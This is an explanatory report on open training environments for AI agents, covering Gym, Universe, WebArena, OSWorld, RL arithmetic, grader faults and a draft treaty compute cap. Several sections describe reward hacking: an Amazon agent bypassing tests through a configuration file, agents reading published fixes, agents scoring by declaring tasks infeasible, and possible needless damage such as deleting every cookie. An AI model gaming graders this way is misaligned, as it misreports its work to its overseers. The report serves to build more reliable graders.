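# Open environment libraries for training AI agents, and what they let developers with little compute do

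## Environments, agent training and compute caps

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps. At each step, the model takes an action, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking on a web page, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Developers train agents largely by having them practise in an *environment*, which is software where the model can act and see the results. They give the model tasks there, score its attempts and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Frontier companies keep most of their environments private, but the stock of environments that anyone can download has been growing since 2016, when OpenAI released a library called Gym.

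Suppose a developer with a fixed limit on compute (the amount of calculation used in training) wants to train an agent with that stock of free environments. They start from Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026 and which, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), gained popularity on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face faster than any model before it. Its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are open, so the developer may run the model and train it further. If they can train an agent about as capable as the best, small laboratories can do cheaply what now takes large ones, and a legal limit on compute would restrain much less than its supporters hope. How capable the agent can become depends on what the environments save, how much compute the developer still needs, and how good the downloaded model already is.

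### One bug fix, from report to score

Engineers can turn a software bug fix into training material for AI agents. For example, a user reports that an open-source calendar library crashes when a program adds one month to 31 January, and a maintainer repairs the function and adds tests for it. The *environment* is the repository as it stood just before the repair, packaged with the operating system and software it needs. A *task* adds an instruction (the user's report), a starting state (the unrepaired code) and a *grader*, the program that scores an attempt. Here the grader runs unit tests, short programs that each check one behaviour of the code. Some of these tests fail on the unrepaired code and should pass after a successful attempt, while others already pass and must keep passing. A *taskset* is a collection of many tasks with the same format and grading method.

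Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter and found that the distinction between "environment" and "task" is unclear in practice. A coding environment often holds a single task, because setting up another repository is fairly easy, while a working copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks.

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs a *harness* to turn that text into actions. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) defines the harness as the executable program that orchestrates the model's calls throughout a task. It assembles what the model reads at each step, executes the model's tool calls and returns the results. A developer can swap the harness without changing the model's weights, and a better one may raise an agent's score without any training. The agent's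 commands run in a *sandbox*, an isolated container or virtual machine, so that a mistaken deletion harms nothing outside it.

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon runs such tasks by the million. The agent alternates between model output and commands. In the calendar example, it might list the files, reproduce the crash, change three lines and run the code again. When it stops, the training software extracts a patch, which is the difference between the agent's version of the code and the original. The software then applies the patch in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. The test result determines the reward, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. One complete attempt is called a *rollout*, and the full record of its actions, observations and reasoning is called a *trajectory*.

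The second sandbox is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score without doing the task as intended. An earlier Amazon agent had used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, so the software now leaves such files out of the patch. In a code repository, an agent might also look up the published solution or read later commits that already contain the repair. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of a good environment.

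Graders can also reject correct solutions. Yan and colleagues took 500 tasks and ran the known correct patch for each under several execution conditions. The verdict changed with the conditions for 15 tasks, and for 11 of those it changed when the sandbox had no outbound network access. Amazon therefore runs a *reference-solution check* before training, which requires that the known solution pass and an empty patch fail. The check removed two tasks because the empty patch passed. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, writes the same rule as two equations, R(start) = 0 and R(solved) = 1, where R is the grader's score for a state of the environment. The check takes little compute and catches broken tasks. It cannot show that the grader would reject a plausible but wrong repair, so *UI-Mate* adds a separate stage that stress-tests the graders.

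### Evaluation, imitation and reinforcement learning

The same calendar task can be used in three ways. For evaluation, a developer runs the agent on this and many other tasks and reports the share it solves, without changing the model's weights. For *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer collects trajectories that passed, often from a stronger *teacher model*, and trains the model to imitate them. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the developer updates the model's weights using its own graded rollouts.

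Imitation needs only one good trajectory per task. RL needs several attempts that differ in score, because it learns from the comparison. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, set out the arithmetic for a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts one task several times. Each attempt then receives an *advantage*:

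advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model tries the calendar bug four times and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. The update makes the text and actions of the successful attempt more probable and those of the failures less so, and a built-in limit keeps any single update from changing the model too much. The model doesn't need to be shown a correct repair. But every step in the successful attempt gets credit, including any that did nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues list the difficulty of tracing a final score back to particular steps among the largely unsolved problems of training on long tasks.

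If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The developer still pays for the four rollouts, so tasks that are too hard or too easy for the model waste money. If a model solves a task 2 per cent of the time, the chance that it fails all eight attempts in a group of eight is 0.98⁸, or about 85 per cent. At a success rate of 30 per cent, fewer than 6 such groups in 100 are wasted. A public taskset can thus be productive for one starting model and close to useless for a weaker one. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, and one suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time.

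Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much RL adds after SFT on a very small budget. They built and published an environment in which a model diagnoses faults in AI training jobs, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on it. On the harder test tasks, the untrained model averaged 0.309 out of 1. SFT on correct answers raised the average to 0.828, and sixty steps of GRPO after that raised it to 0.830, a gain too small to tell from chance. The same sixty steps without SFT reached only 0.325.

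Sagtani and Garg suggest an explanation consistent with the arithmetic above. On the tasks that the model had not fully mastered after SFT, its three test attempts often received the same score (95 of 160 tasks), so comparing attempts within a group provided little signal. The setting favoured imitation, though. The demonstrations were perfect, because the program that generated the tasks also generated the answers, and the RL stage was short. A developer working with a real code repository does not have an unlimited supply of flawless demonstrations and uses a larger model. The result does show that knowing an agent was trained with RL in an open environment tells us little about where its ability came from.

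### Chips, ordinary processors and people

Two parts of RL need accelerator chips, the specialised processors (mostly GPUs) that run large models. One is inference, in which the model generates rollouts. The other is learning, in which the software computes updates to the weights. Most of the Amazon runs used 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips, eight for inference and eight for learning.

The sandboxes run on ordinary processors, which in the calendar task run the library, execute the agent's commands and perform the unit tests. For coding agents, most of the money goes into generating the model's attempts and then updating the model. Yan and colleagues estimate sandbox costs at 1.7 to 4.0 per cent of GPU costs at list prices. In the rollouts they sampled, a sandbox spent 74 to 91 per cent of its time waiting for the model to produce the next action. These proportions would shift for heavier environments,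 such as full desktops, or for graders that are themselves language models and need accelerators too.

To create tasks, people have to choose bugs worth fixing, write instructions that match the tests and close the loopholes that agents find. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that checking a task against reward hacking takes "many many iterations", and several interviewees described quality control across a growing staff of task writers as the main obstacle to increasing production. Language models can do part of this work. *UI-Mate* generates its tasks automatically because writing them by hand is expensive, which shifts some of the spending from labor to compute.

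A free environment saves a developer most of the human labour and engineering needed to build one, but it doesn't shorten rollouts. Published trajectories save more, because a developer who trains a model to imitate them skips the inference that produced them. However, the model can learn from them only what the teacher model could already do.

### A compute cap in treaty form

A *compute cap* is a legal or treaty limit on the computation used in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft of one. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published it in November 2025. It proposes a coalition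 led by the United States and China that would enforce three thresholds. No state has adopted the proposal.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Time to reach it on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Above this, training needs advance reporting and approval | about 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Above this, the draft bans post-training | about 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Above this, the draft bans all training | about 2 years |

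The times assume that the chips run at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, are also the largest group of chips that the draft would allow outside monitored facilities.

Article IV, on training, exempts runs below 10²² FLOP from all oversight. For a larger run, the state must first hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on an official list. The coalition's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause.

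The 10²³ FLOP threshold matters most for the developer with the downloaded model. *Pre-training* is the first large training run, mostly on text, and *post-training* is everything after it, including SFT and RL. The draft also counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. By Scher and colleagues' count, in their notes on Article IV, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had openly released the weights of many of them. Nobody can prevent people from using weights that are already public, but Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to prevent "large modifications to them via post-training", and the separate, lower limit is meant to do that. Whether a limit of 10²³ FLOP prevents large modifications is an empirical question, and public environments affect the answer because the limit achieves less the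 more an agent can learn per unit of compute.

Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, and it names reinforcement learning, but it has no separate rule for the inference that produces rollouts. The natural reading is that rollouts count towards the cap, since the update cannot happen without them. A narrower reading would leave a developer much more room under the cap, because half the accelerators in a typical Amazon run do inference.

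The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has defended its numbers as cautious. It would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure those until a model exists, and nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. It also cites an estimate that the compute required for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that rate held for post-training, 10²³ FLOP would achieve in two years what takes nine times as much compute now. To keep the compute requirement from falling, the draft restricts research that would make training general-purpose models much more efficient, and it forbids publishing any research the coalition prohibits. An improved recipe for training agents could easily count as prohibited research, and new environments might too.

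Other proposed caps are far higher. Existing laws also set higher thresholds, 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53, but developers who exceed them face extra duties rather than a ban.

### Two developers short of compute, and three meanings of "reproduce"

A developer may lack compute because they cannot afford more or because the law forbids them to use more. Developers who cannot afford more are common today. Sagtani and Garg ran their whole study on one rented chip for $8.69. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports training agents from 8-billion-parameter models, where each run used four H200 chips for about three days. Every free component helps developers at this scale; free tasks, for example, leave them more money for rollouts. They also benefit as chips get cheaper and better starting models appear every few months.

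A developer with capped compute may still have plenty of money. Under the draft agreement, a large company could hire as many task writers as it liked, buy private environments and rent ordinary processors for its sandboxes without using any of its compute allowance. Free environments would save it money but no FLOP. It would gain from environments only where a model learns more per rollout from better tasks, and it could get such tasks without a public library. Cheaper chips would not raise its limit. It also could not count on better starting models, because a worldwide ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would cut off the supply of larger ones. Evidence that an academic group trained a good agent for a few thousand dollars therefore applies only partly to a capped company. It shows that little compute was enough, given a starting model that somebody else had trained without a cap.

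"Reproducing frontier agent training" can mean three things that differ greatly in difficulty. One is reproducing the method, which means running the same kind of procedure with graded rollouts, a harness and RL updates. Sagtani and Garg did this for less than the price of a lunch, but their RL stage achieved almost nothing.

It can mean matching a given past score, such as the best agent's result on a fixed benchmark a year ago. This is a real test of ability, but it gets easier as starting models improve, so reporting only the final score is misleading. If a developer starts from a 2026 model and beats a 2024 record, the downloaded model may account for the whole result. The difference between the scores before and after training is a better measure of what the training added.

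It can also mean matching today's best capability, which keeps improving. Open-weight models are not far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026, and Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. However, these lags are for models from well-funded companies. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI made this model from its predecessor, Kimi K3, using substantially more RL compute, spread across hundreds of task domains.

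A small developer can download the model that this spending produced but will struggle to build on it. The model shares its base with its predecessor, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. The sixteen H100s that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total. A developer limited to such a cluster could not fit the model in memory to run it, let alone train it, and would have to start from a smaller one.

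## OpenAI Gym and Universe: one interface for many environments

Researchers who used the first public environments trained small neural networks from random weights instead of starting with a downloaded model, so an agent had to learn everything inside the environment. The early libraries show what developers can do with free environments but without a good starting model.

### Atari games before 2016

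*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented free software that connects learning programs to games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console. An emulator, a program that imitates the console, runs the game. At each step the agent receives the screen as an array of pixels and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. The reward is usually the change in the game's score.

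The console was so simple that a modern computer could emulate it at up to 6,000 frames per second, 100 times the normal speed. Bellemare and colleagues gave each agent 5,000 training episodes (an older word for rollouts) per game, each lasting at most five minutes of play. That could take 17 days at normal speed, but the emulator can produce the same frames in about four hours at full speed.

Bellemare and colleagues' agents beat simple baselines, such as pressing random buttons, in 40 of 55 games. In a few others, including Tennis, the best policy was to do nothing, because an agent that doesn't play loses no points. The agents learned each game from scratch, but the researchers tuned the learning methods on only five games and then tested them on the other 50. One method did reasonably well on the first five and much worse on the rest.

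Other collections existed, including RLLab for simulated robots, but a researcher who wanted to try one algorithm on both Atari games and robots had to connect it to each collection separately.

### Reset and step

OpenAI released Gym in April 2016 to put such collections behind one interface. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, describe a library that included the Atari games, simulated robots, Go on a small board and several textbook problems. One of the textbook problems is CartPole, in which a pole stands on a cart and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. In Gym's original form, one episode looks like this:

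```python
env = gym.make("CartPole-v0")
observation = env.reset()
done = False
while not done:
    action = agent.act(observation)
    observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
```

`reset` puts the cart and pole in a starting position and returns the first observation as four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation speed. The agent picks an action. `step` carries it out, advances the simulation by a fraction of a second and returns the new observation, a reward (1 for each step the pole stays up), a signal showing whether the episode has ended, and some diagnostic information. The learning algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the agent, either during the loop or afterwards.

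If a researcher replaces the environment name in the first line of the code with that of an Atari game, the other lines still work. The agent only has to accept the new kind of observation and produce the new kind of action, and each environment specifies both in a standard format. CartPole accepts one of two actions, while a simulated robot may need a list of real numbers, one per motor, so an algorithm built for a few discrete choices can't control the robot. But it can run on every environment with discrete choices, including those that other people publish later. Connecting ten algorithms to fifty environments would take 500 pieces of code if each pair needed its own, but a shared interface reduces that to 60, one for each algorithm and environment.

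The calendar repair fits the same pattern. `reset` restores the unrepaired code and returns the user's report, `step` runs one command and returns its output, and the reward stays at 0 until the tests run. OpenEnv, a recent protocol for language-model agents, still uses these two functions.

Brockman and colleagues used "environment" to mean an environment with one task built in. For example, the name CartPole-v0 refers to both the simulated cart and the goal of keeping the pole up.

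### What the interface left open

Gym standardised the environment but deliberately did not standardise the agent. It also gave every environment a version number. If OpenAI changed how CartPole-v0 behaved, it would name the new version CartPole-v1, so that nobody would compare scores from two different problems.

Gym did much less to standardise evaluation than to standardise the interface. Researchers usually trained and tested on the same environment, which rewards memorisation, and Gym had no hidden test set. Brockman and colleagues asked users to publish their code and describe their method so that others could judge whether the method had overfitted. Researchers also used different test procedures despite sharing an interface. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) documented how far evaluation methods on the Atari games had diverged.

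Brockman and colleagues also saw that anyone could raise a final score by using more compute, which would turn a leaderboard into "a comparison of computational resources rather than algorithm quality". They wanted researchers to report how much experience an agent needed as well as its final performance. For a developer with a fixed amount of compute, the experience needed matters at least as much as the record score.

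The single end signal hid an ambiguity. An episode may end because the pole fell or because it reached a time limit with the pole still upright. Many algorithms estimate the *value* of a state, which is the sum of expected future rewards. For each step of delay, they multiply a reward by a *discount* slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less:

- if the pole fell: value = last reward
- if time ran out: value = last reward + discount × estimated value of the next state

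With a reward of 1 per step and a discount of 0.99, a pole that stays balanced forever has a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100. An algorithm that mistakes the time limit for a fall gives the same balanced pole a value of 1 on the last step before the limit, so it learns to greatly undervalue a good position. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the fix, which replaces the single end-of-episode signal with two, *terminated* for a fall and *truncated* for the time limit.

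The Farama Foundation (2022), a non-profit that maintains RL software, says in its founding announcement that Gym had no active maintainer by late 2020. In early 2021, OpenAI handed control to the volunteers behind PettingZoo, a library for environments with several agents, which Gym had never supported. By then, even installing Gym often failed. The volunteers repaired Gym and in October 2022 released a separately maintained copy, Gymnasium, as its successor. People had installed Gym more than 43 million times, and over 32,000 GitHub projects used it.

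An environment is software, so unlike a labelled image, it stops working as the software it depends on changes. For *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, Kulak (2026) gathered 146 free libraries with Gym-compatible interfaces. They relied on such different versions of Python and other packages that he had to put each library in its own container to use them together.

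### Universe and the first web tasks

In December 2016, OpenAI tried to turn almost any program into a Gym environment with *Universe* (2016). Universe put each program in a container and connected the agent through a remote desktop, so the agent saw the pixels on the screen and sent key presses and mouse movements, as a person would. It needed no access to the program's code. The first release included 1,000 Flash browser games, the Atari games and 80 small browser tasks. Jack Clark, who worked on the launch, argued that day in *Issue 19* of his newsletter *Import AI* (Clark, 2016) that environments and computation were replacing static datasets as the field's strategic battleground.

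OpenAI abandoned Universe within a year and a half. *Retro Contest* (2018), OpenAI's April announcement of a competition, says the company had been unable to get good results with Universe because its environments ran asynchronously and only in real time, and because detecting the state of a game from the screen was often unreliable.

The first two reasons come from using ordinary programs. An Atari emulator waits for the agent between steps, but a Flash game keeps running. OpenAI warned in its documentation that agents could take no "thinking breaks". Researchers also couldn't speed the game up, so practice that takes four hours in an emulator would take 17 days in a single copy of a Universe game. They could run many copies at once, but each copy had to transmit its own screen.

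Each Flash game in Universe stored its score differently, so OpenAI trained an image-recognition model to read the score off the screen. At launch, only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had a reward, so agents could observe the other 900 but got no feedback on their actions. Universe's replacement, Gym Retro, returned to using emulators and read game variables directly from memory. It grew to over 1,000 games by May 2018. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* repository has been archived since 29 May 2026.

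The 80 browser tasks, called Mini World of Bits or MiniWoB, lasted longer. They range from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to real websites. Crowdworkers wrote questions and recorded how they found the answers online, and the software saved the web traffic so that an agent could later practise on an offline approximation of the site. This approximation contained only the pages that had been saved, whereas the later library WebArena provides working copies of whole websites.

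Andrej Karpathy, who led the web-agent work within Universe, later explained its failure differently. In 2025, he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the project came "way too early". An agent that starts by clicking at random almost never completes a task, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. In his view, developers first needed language models, whose training on text gives an agent a useful understanding of what it sees.

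Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a form requires five correct clicks in a row and each screen has 20 things to click. A random agent needs 20⁵, or 3.2 million, attempts on average to succeed once. At ten seconds per attempt, that takes about a year. A faster simulator would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the number of attempts, which grows twentyfold with every extra click.

Results on the browser tasks also support Karpathy's view. OpenAI reported at the launch that RL had struggled to find solutions to some of them, while imitating recorded human demonstrations worked. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) found in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* that learning stagnates when an agent cannot discover a successful sequence of actions, and that on the web a single mistake can ruin the whole sequence. They used demonstrations to narrow what the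 agent tried. The Farama Foundation now maintains MiniWoB++, their extended version of the tasks.

### Free environments and costly training

A single Gym environment took almost no computing power to run, and this spread research methods widely. Towers and colleagues list five free libraries of training algorithms that work with the interface, so a student could download both the environment and the algorithm for an experiment. In *Learning to Play* (2020), a textbook that teaches with Gym, Plaat promises that readers without "Google-scale compute power" will be able to build a working self-learning program. In OpenAI's 2018 contest, entrants trained agents on levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, and OpenAI tested them on new levels made for the contest. According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* results (2018), all the top entries tuned or extended existing algorithms, such as PPO,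 from which today's GRPO descends. The best entry scored 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000.

Large organisations still produced the most famous results. The Farama Foundation observed that projects like those that mastered Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 generally had more than 15 specialists, and it blamed poor tools for this. Better tools would certainly have helped, but training the agents would still have been expensive.

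Kulak's project shows how much training is still needed once the environments are free and connected. Its 146 libraries contained about 15,000 environments. He first trained specialist agents from scratch, each on a single environment, for 3 million steps at a time. He then trained one model with 308 million parameters to imitate the best of them, using data from about 3,000 environments.

| Stage | Hardware | Time |
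|---|---|---|
| Training specialists and recording their actions | 16 H200 chips, 8 smaller RTX 4090 chips and 608 processor cores | 12 weeks |
| Training one model to imitate them | 16 H200 chips | 6 days |

Producing the experience took 14 times as much H200 server time as training the final model. Simulation was often the largest part of the computation, because each step takes little compute but there were billions of them. The final model matched the specialists in about 1,000 environments and reached at least 80 per cent of their performance in more than 1,600. Kulak tested it mainly on environments it had trained on, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in new ones. He used only 19 per cent of his collection because he lacked the compute for the rest, so a larger free collection would not have helped him.

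### From games to language-model agents

In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) used automated text analysis to trace how environments changed. They started from 2,183 papers, examined over 200 important environments in detail, and found that the field has split in two. In one part, dominated by language models, agents bring knowledge from their earlier training and act by producing text, calling software tools or operating interfaces. In the other, agents still specialise in a particular domain, such as controlling a robot. The study measures what researchers publish, so companies' private training may look different.

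The study also finds that rewards have moved from frequent signals, such as points in a game, towards sparse ones that arrive only at the end. The early web agents failed because their rewards were sparse. Sparse rewards are workable now because a language model can often solve a task a few times in a hundred attempts before any training, which is enough for RL to begin.

This advantage may not extend to the other half of the field. In preliminary experiments, Kulak saw no measurable improvement when he started from a language model's weights instead of random ones. Many of his environments give the agent only numbers, such as stock levels or motor readings, and knowledge gained from text may be of little use there. That knowledge is more useful on a web form. The agents of 2016 had to discover by accident what a button marked "Submit" does, while a language model has already been trained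 on many texts that mention such buttons.

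## WebArena and OSWorld: copies of websites and desktops

Language models know what a "Submit" button does, but they still need practice using one. Live websites are poorly suited to this because they may block the agent with a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out), their content changes from week to week, and an agent could place a real order by mistake. WebArena, released in 2023, and OSWorld, released in 2024, let agents work on copies of websites and desktops that run on the researcher's own machines. Researchers built both to test existing models, with a few hundred tasks each, and other groups had to rework them before agents could train on them.

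### A forum post in WebArena

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) builds its copies from open-source programs of the kind that run many real sites, filled with data sampled from those sites. The copies are an online shop, a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, a version of the code-hosting site GitLab and the administration pages of an online store. They come with a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of English Wikipedia. The sites run in Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs, and a script returns them to a fixed starting state. Unlike the saved pages in World of Bits, the sites have working databases, so a product the agent puts in its basket stays there.

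In one task, the agent must post a question on the forum asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent starts on a freshly reset forum, with a user account prepared for it. At each step it receives the page's address, the list of open tabs and the page's content, either as a screenshot or as text. The text is often an *accessibility tree*, a compact numbered list of the buttons, links and passages on the page. The agent responds with an action such as `click [1582]`. To complete the task, it might open the list of forums, choose "nyc", start a new post, type the question and submit it.

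The grader then finds the latest post and makes two checks:

- the post's address contains `/f/nyc`
- the post's text contains `a car in NYC`

The grader doesn't check the clicks, so the agent earns the reward however it arrives at such a post. The second check is crude, though, because "Do I need a car in New York?" fails it and "I crashed a car in NYC" passes.

Other tasks ask for information, such as when the user last bought shampoo. For those, the grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Depending on the task, it requires an exact match, checks that the agent's answer contains certain phrases, or uses GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. A few tasks are impossible, and the agent should say so.

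Zhou and colleagues wrote 241 task templates and filled them in to make 812 tasks. Five computer science students solved 78.24 per cent of a sample of 170 tasks. The best agent, which used GPT-4, solved 14.41 per cent. When the prompt also included an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9 per cent of the possible tasks and its score fell to 11.70 per cent. *VisualWebArena* (2024) followed with tasks that also require the agent to understand pictures.

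### Deleting cookies in OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) copies a whole computer, because office work moves between a browser, a spreadsheet and a folder of files. The agents work in a *virtual machine*, software that imitates a computer well enough to run an operating system. A *snapshot* stores the machine's complete state, and restoring the snapshot undoes everything the agent did.

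In one OSWorld task, a user wants to get rid of "all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved". A configuration file specifies which virtual machine snapshot to restore and which files and programs to open. The agent receives a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. It acts by writing Python commands for the mouse and keyboard, such as `click(300, 540)`, and can also declare that it has finished or that the task is infeasible. For this task, it has to work out that "tracking things" means cookies, find the stored site data in Chrome's settings and delete Amazon's entries. When it stops, one function copies the cookie data out of the virtual machine and another checks whether any Amazon cookies remain. An agent that deleted every cookie in the browser would presumably pass too. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their graders do little to check for needless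 damage.

Desktop programs store their data in many different ways, so OSWorld's 369 tasks needed 134 different grading functions, compared with five for WebArena. Nine students spent about 1,800 hours on the tasks, nearly five hours per task. People who had not used the software before solved 72.36 per cent of the tasks. The best model, GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree, solved 12.24 per cent, and no model that saw only screenshots solved more than 5.80 per cent.

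Thirty of the tasks are infeasible, and an agent earns the full reward on each by declaring it infeasible. An agent that gave this answer to every task would have scored 8.1 per cent, more than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested. This makes low test scores hard to interpret. A weak agent can also get stuck giving up during training, because that is the easiest reward for it to find.

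### Scores in 2026

Agents have since passed the human score on OSWorld. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) gives results from August on a repaired version of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 86.0 per cent, and the best system built around a model solved 90.2 per cent. The human score comes from the original tasks, so the comparison is rough. For WebArena, *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 65.6 per cent.

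Both benchmarks have harder successors, on which agents have more room to improve. OSWorld 2.0 consists of long professional workflows. Steel's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9 per cent with credit for partly finished tasks and 41.7 per cent without, though Anthropic had modified some tasks and grading for that run. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks across a new set of 20 web applications, and some tasks involve audio and video. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 37.0 per cent, and no open-weight model scored above 27.7. Wang and colleagues' comparison from May found a narrower gap between open and closed models on OSWorld-Verified, where the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.7. Open models may therefore be further behind on unfamiliar software than scores on the older test suggest, although the two comparisons use different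 models.

Scores can also vary between papers because of the test set-up. In *CUA-Sandbox*, Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6-Terra at low reasoning effort and cut its replies off at 1,000 tokens (word fragments). It scored only about 22 per cent on three of WebArena's sites.

### Faulty tasks and graders

The OSWorld team spent 400 hours checking its tasks before release. Fifteen months later, the team reported in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) that about ten people had needed roughly two more months to fix over 300 problems, and concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

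Many faults came from the live web, because OSWorld had copied the desktop but not the websites its browser visits. A car-rental site introduced CAPTCHAs, and a speed-test site removed the export function one task needed. Other faults were in the graders. One task asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, and agents could fail it by treating the empty line between them differently from the reference solution. The team had marked another task, about the background in a code editor, as infeasible, but agents could do it by installing an extension. Some starting states were also faulty. A set-up script pressed the down key eight times to place the cursor in a document, but if the word processor was still loading, the cursor ended up in the wrong place.

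*WebArena Verified* reports an audit of all 812 WebArena tasks. It replaces the phrase search, which can pass an answer that contains the right words among wrong ones, with comparisons suited to each type of answer. For tasks that change a site's data, it checks the site's own records. It also removes ambiguity about the format of answers. In a repaired task about airports, shown in ServiceNow's documentation, the agent returns each airport's name, state and postcode in separate fields. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, describes a separate review that corrected 71 wrongly labelled tasks. It counts 176 tasks that used the phrase search.

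Many training papers use WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks that *WebATLAS* (2025) describes as quality-controlled. Its graders still reject correct work. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers re-examined every failure and overturned it only if evidence beyond the agent's own account showed that the agent had met the requirements. This procedure corrects unfair failures but not undeserved passes. Both errors distort test scores and harm RL training. An unfair failure makes the agent less likely to repeat a correct attempt, and an undeserved pass teaches it a trick that it can repeat on every similar task.

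Parts of a copy can also become unavailable over time. *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 of WebArena's 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia that those tasks need could not be downloaded.

### What had to change for training

A few hundred tasks are enough to test an agent but not to train one, and an agent that has practised on the test tasks can't be fairly tested on them. At OSWorld's rate of five hours per task, writing 30,000 more tasks by hand would take one person about 75 years.

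Wang and colleagues automated the work with language models. One agent writes two scripts, which create the starting state and the correctly finished state. A second agent writes the grader from the instruction and the two resulting states, without seeing the scripts. Wang and colleagues separated these jobs because an agent that does both tends to write a grader that repeats its own construction steps instead of checking the task. The agents revise their work until it passes the same reference-solution check, in which the grader must accept the finished state and reject the starting one. Language models then vote on whether each task is clear and hard to cheat, and a teacher model attempts it to confirm that an agent can solve it and that the reward tracks success. This produced 32,112 tasks in 16 desktop programs and 94 imitation web applications.

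RL also needs many copies at once. If eight agents attempt the forum task at the same time on one copy of the forum, the latest post, which the grader looks for, may come from an agent other than the one being graded. Running the attempts one after another is slow, and data left over from one attempt can affect the next. *Surfer 2* cites this leftover data as a reason that running WebArena in parallel on a large scale is impractical. Wang and colleagues' imitation applications avoid the problem by keeping separate data for each attempt, so many agents can share one running program. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes using the same design to train a computer-use model.

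Virtual machines were harder to run in large numbers. According to *ComputerRL* (2025), OSWorld could not spread its virtual machines over several servers, and the machines strained processors, lost their network connections and froze when too many ran together. The ComputerRL team rebuilt the system to run several thousand at once. XLANG Lab moved from 8 or 16 machines on one server to 50 rented from Amazon, which cut an evaluation from over ten hours to minutes. *OSGym* (2025) has all virtual machines share one disk image and stores only each machine's changes. This cut disk use by 88 per cent and made preparing a disk 37 times as fast.

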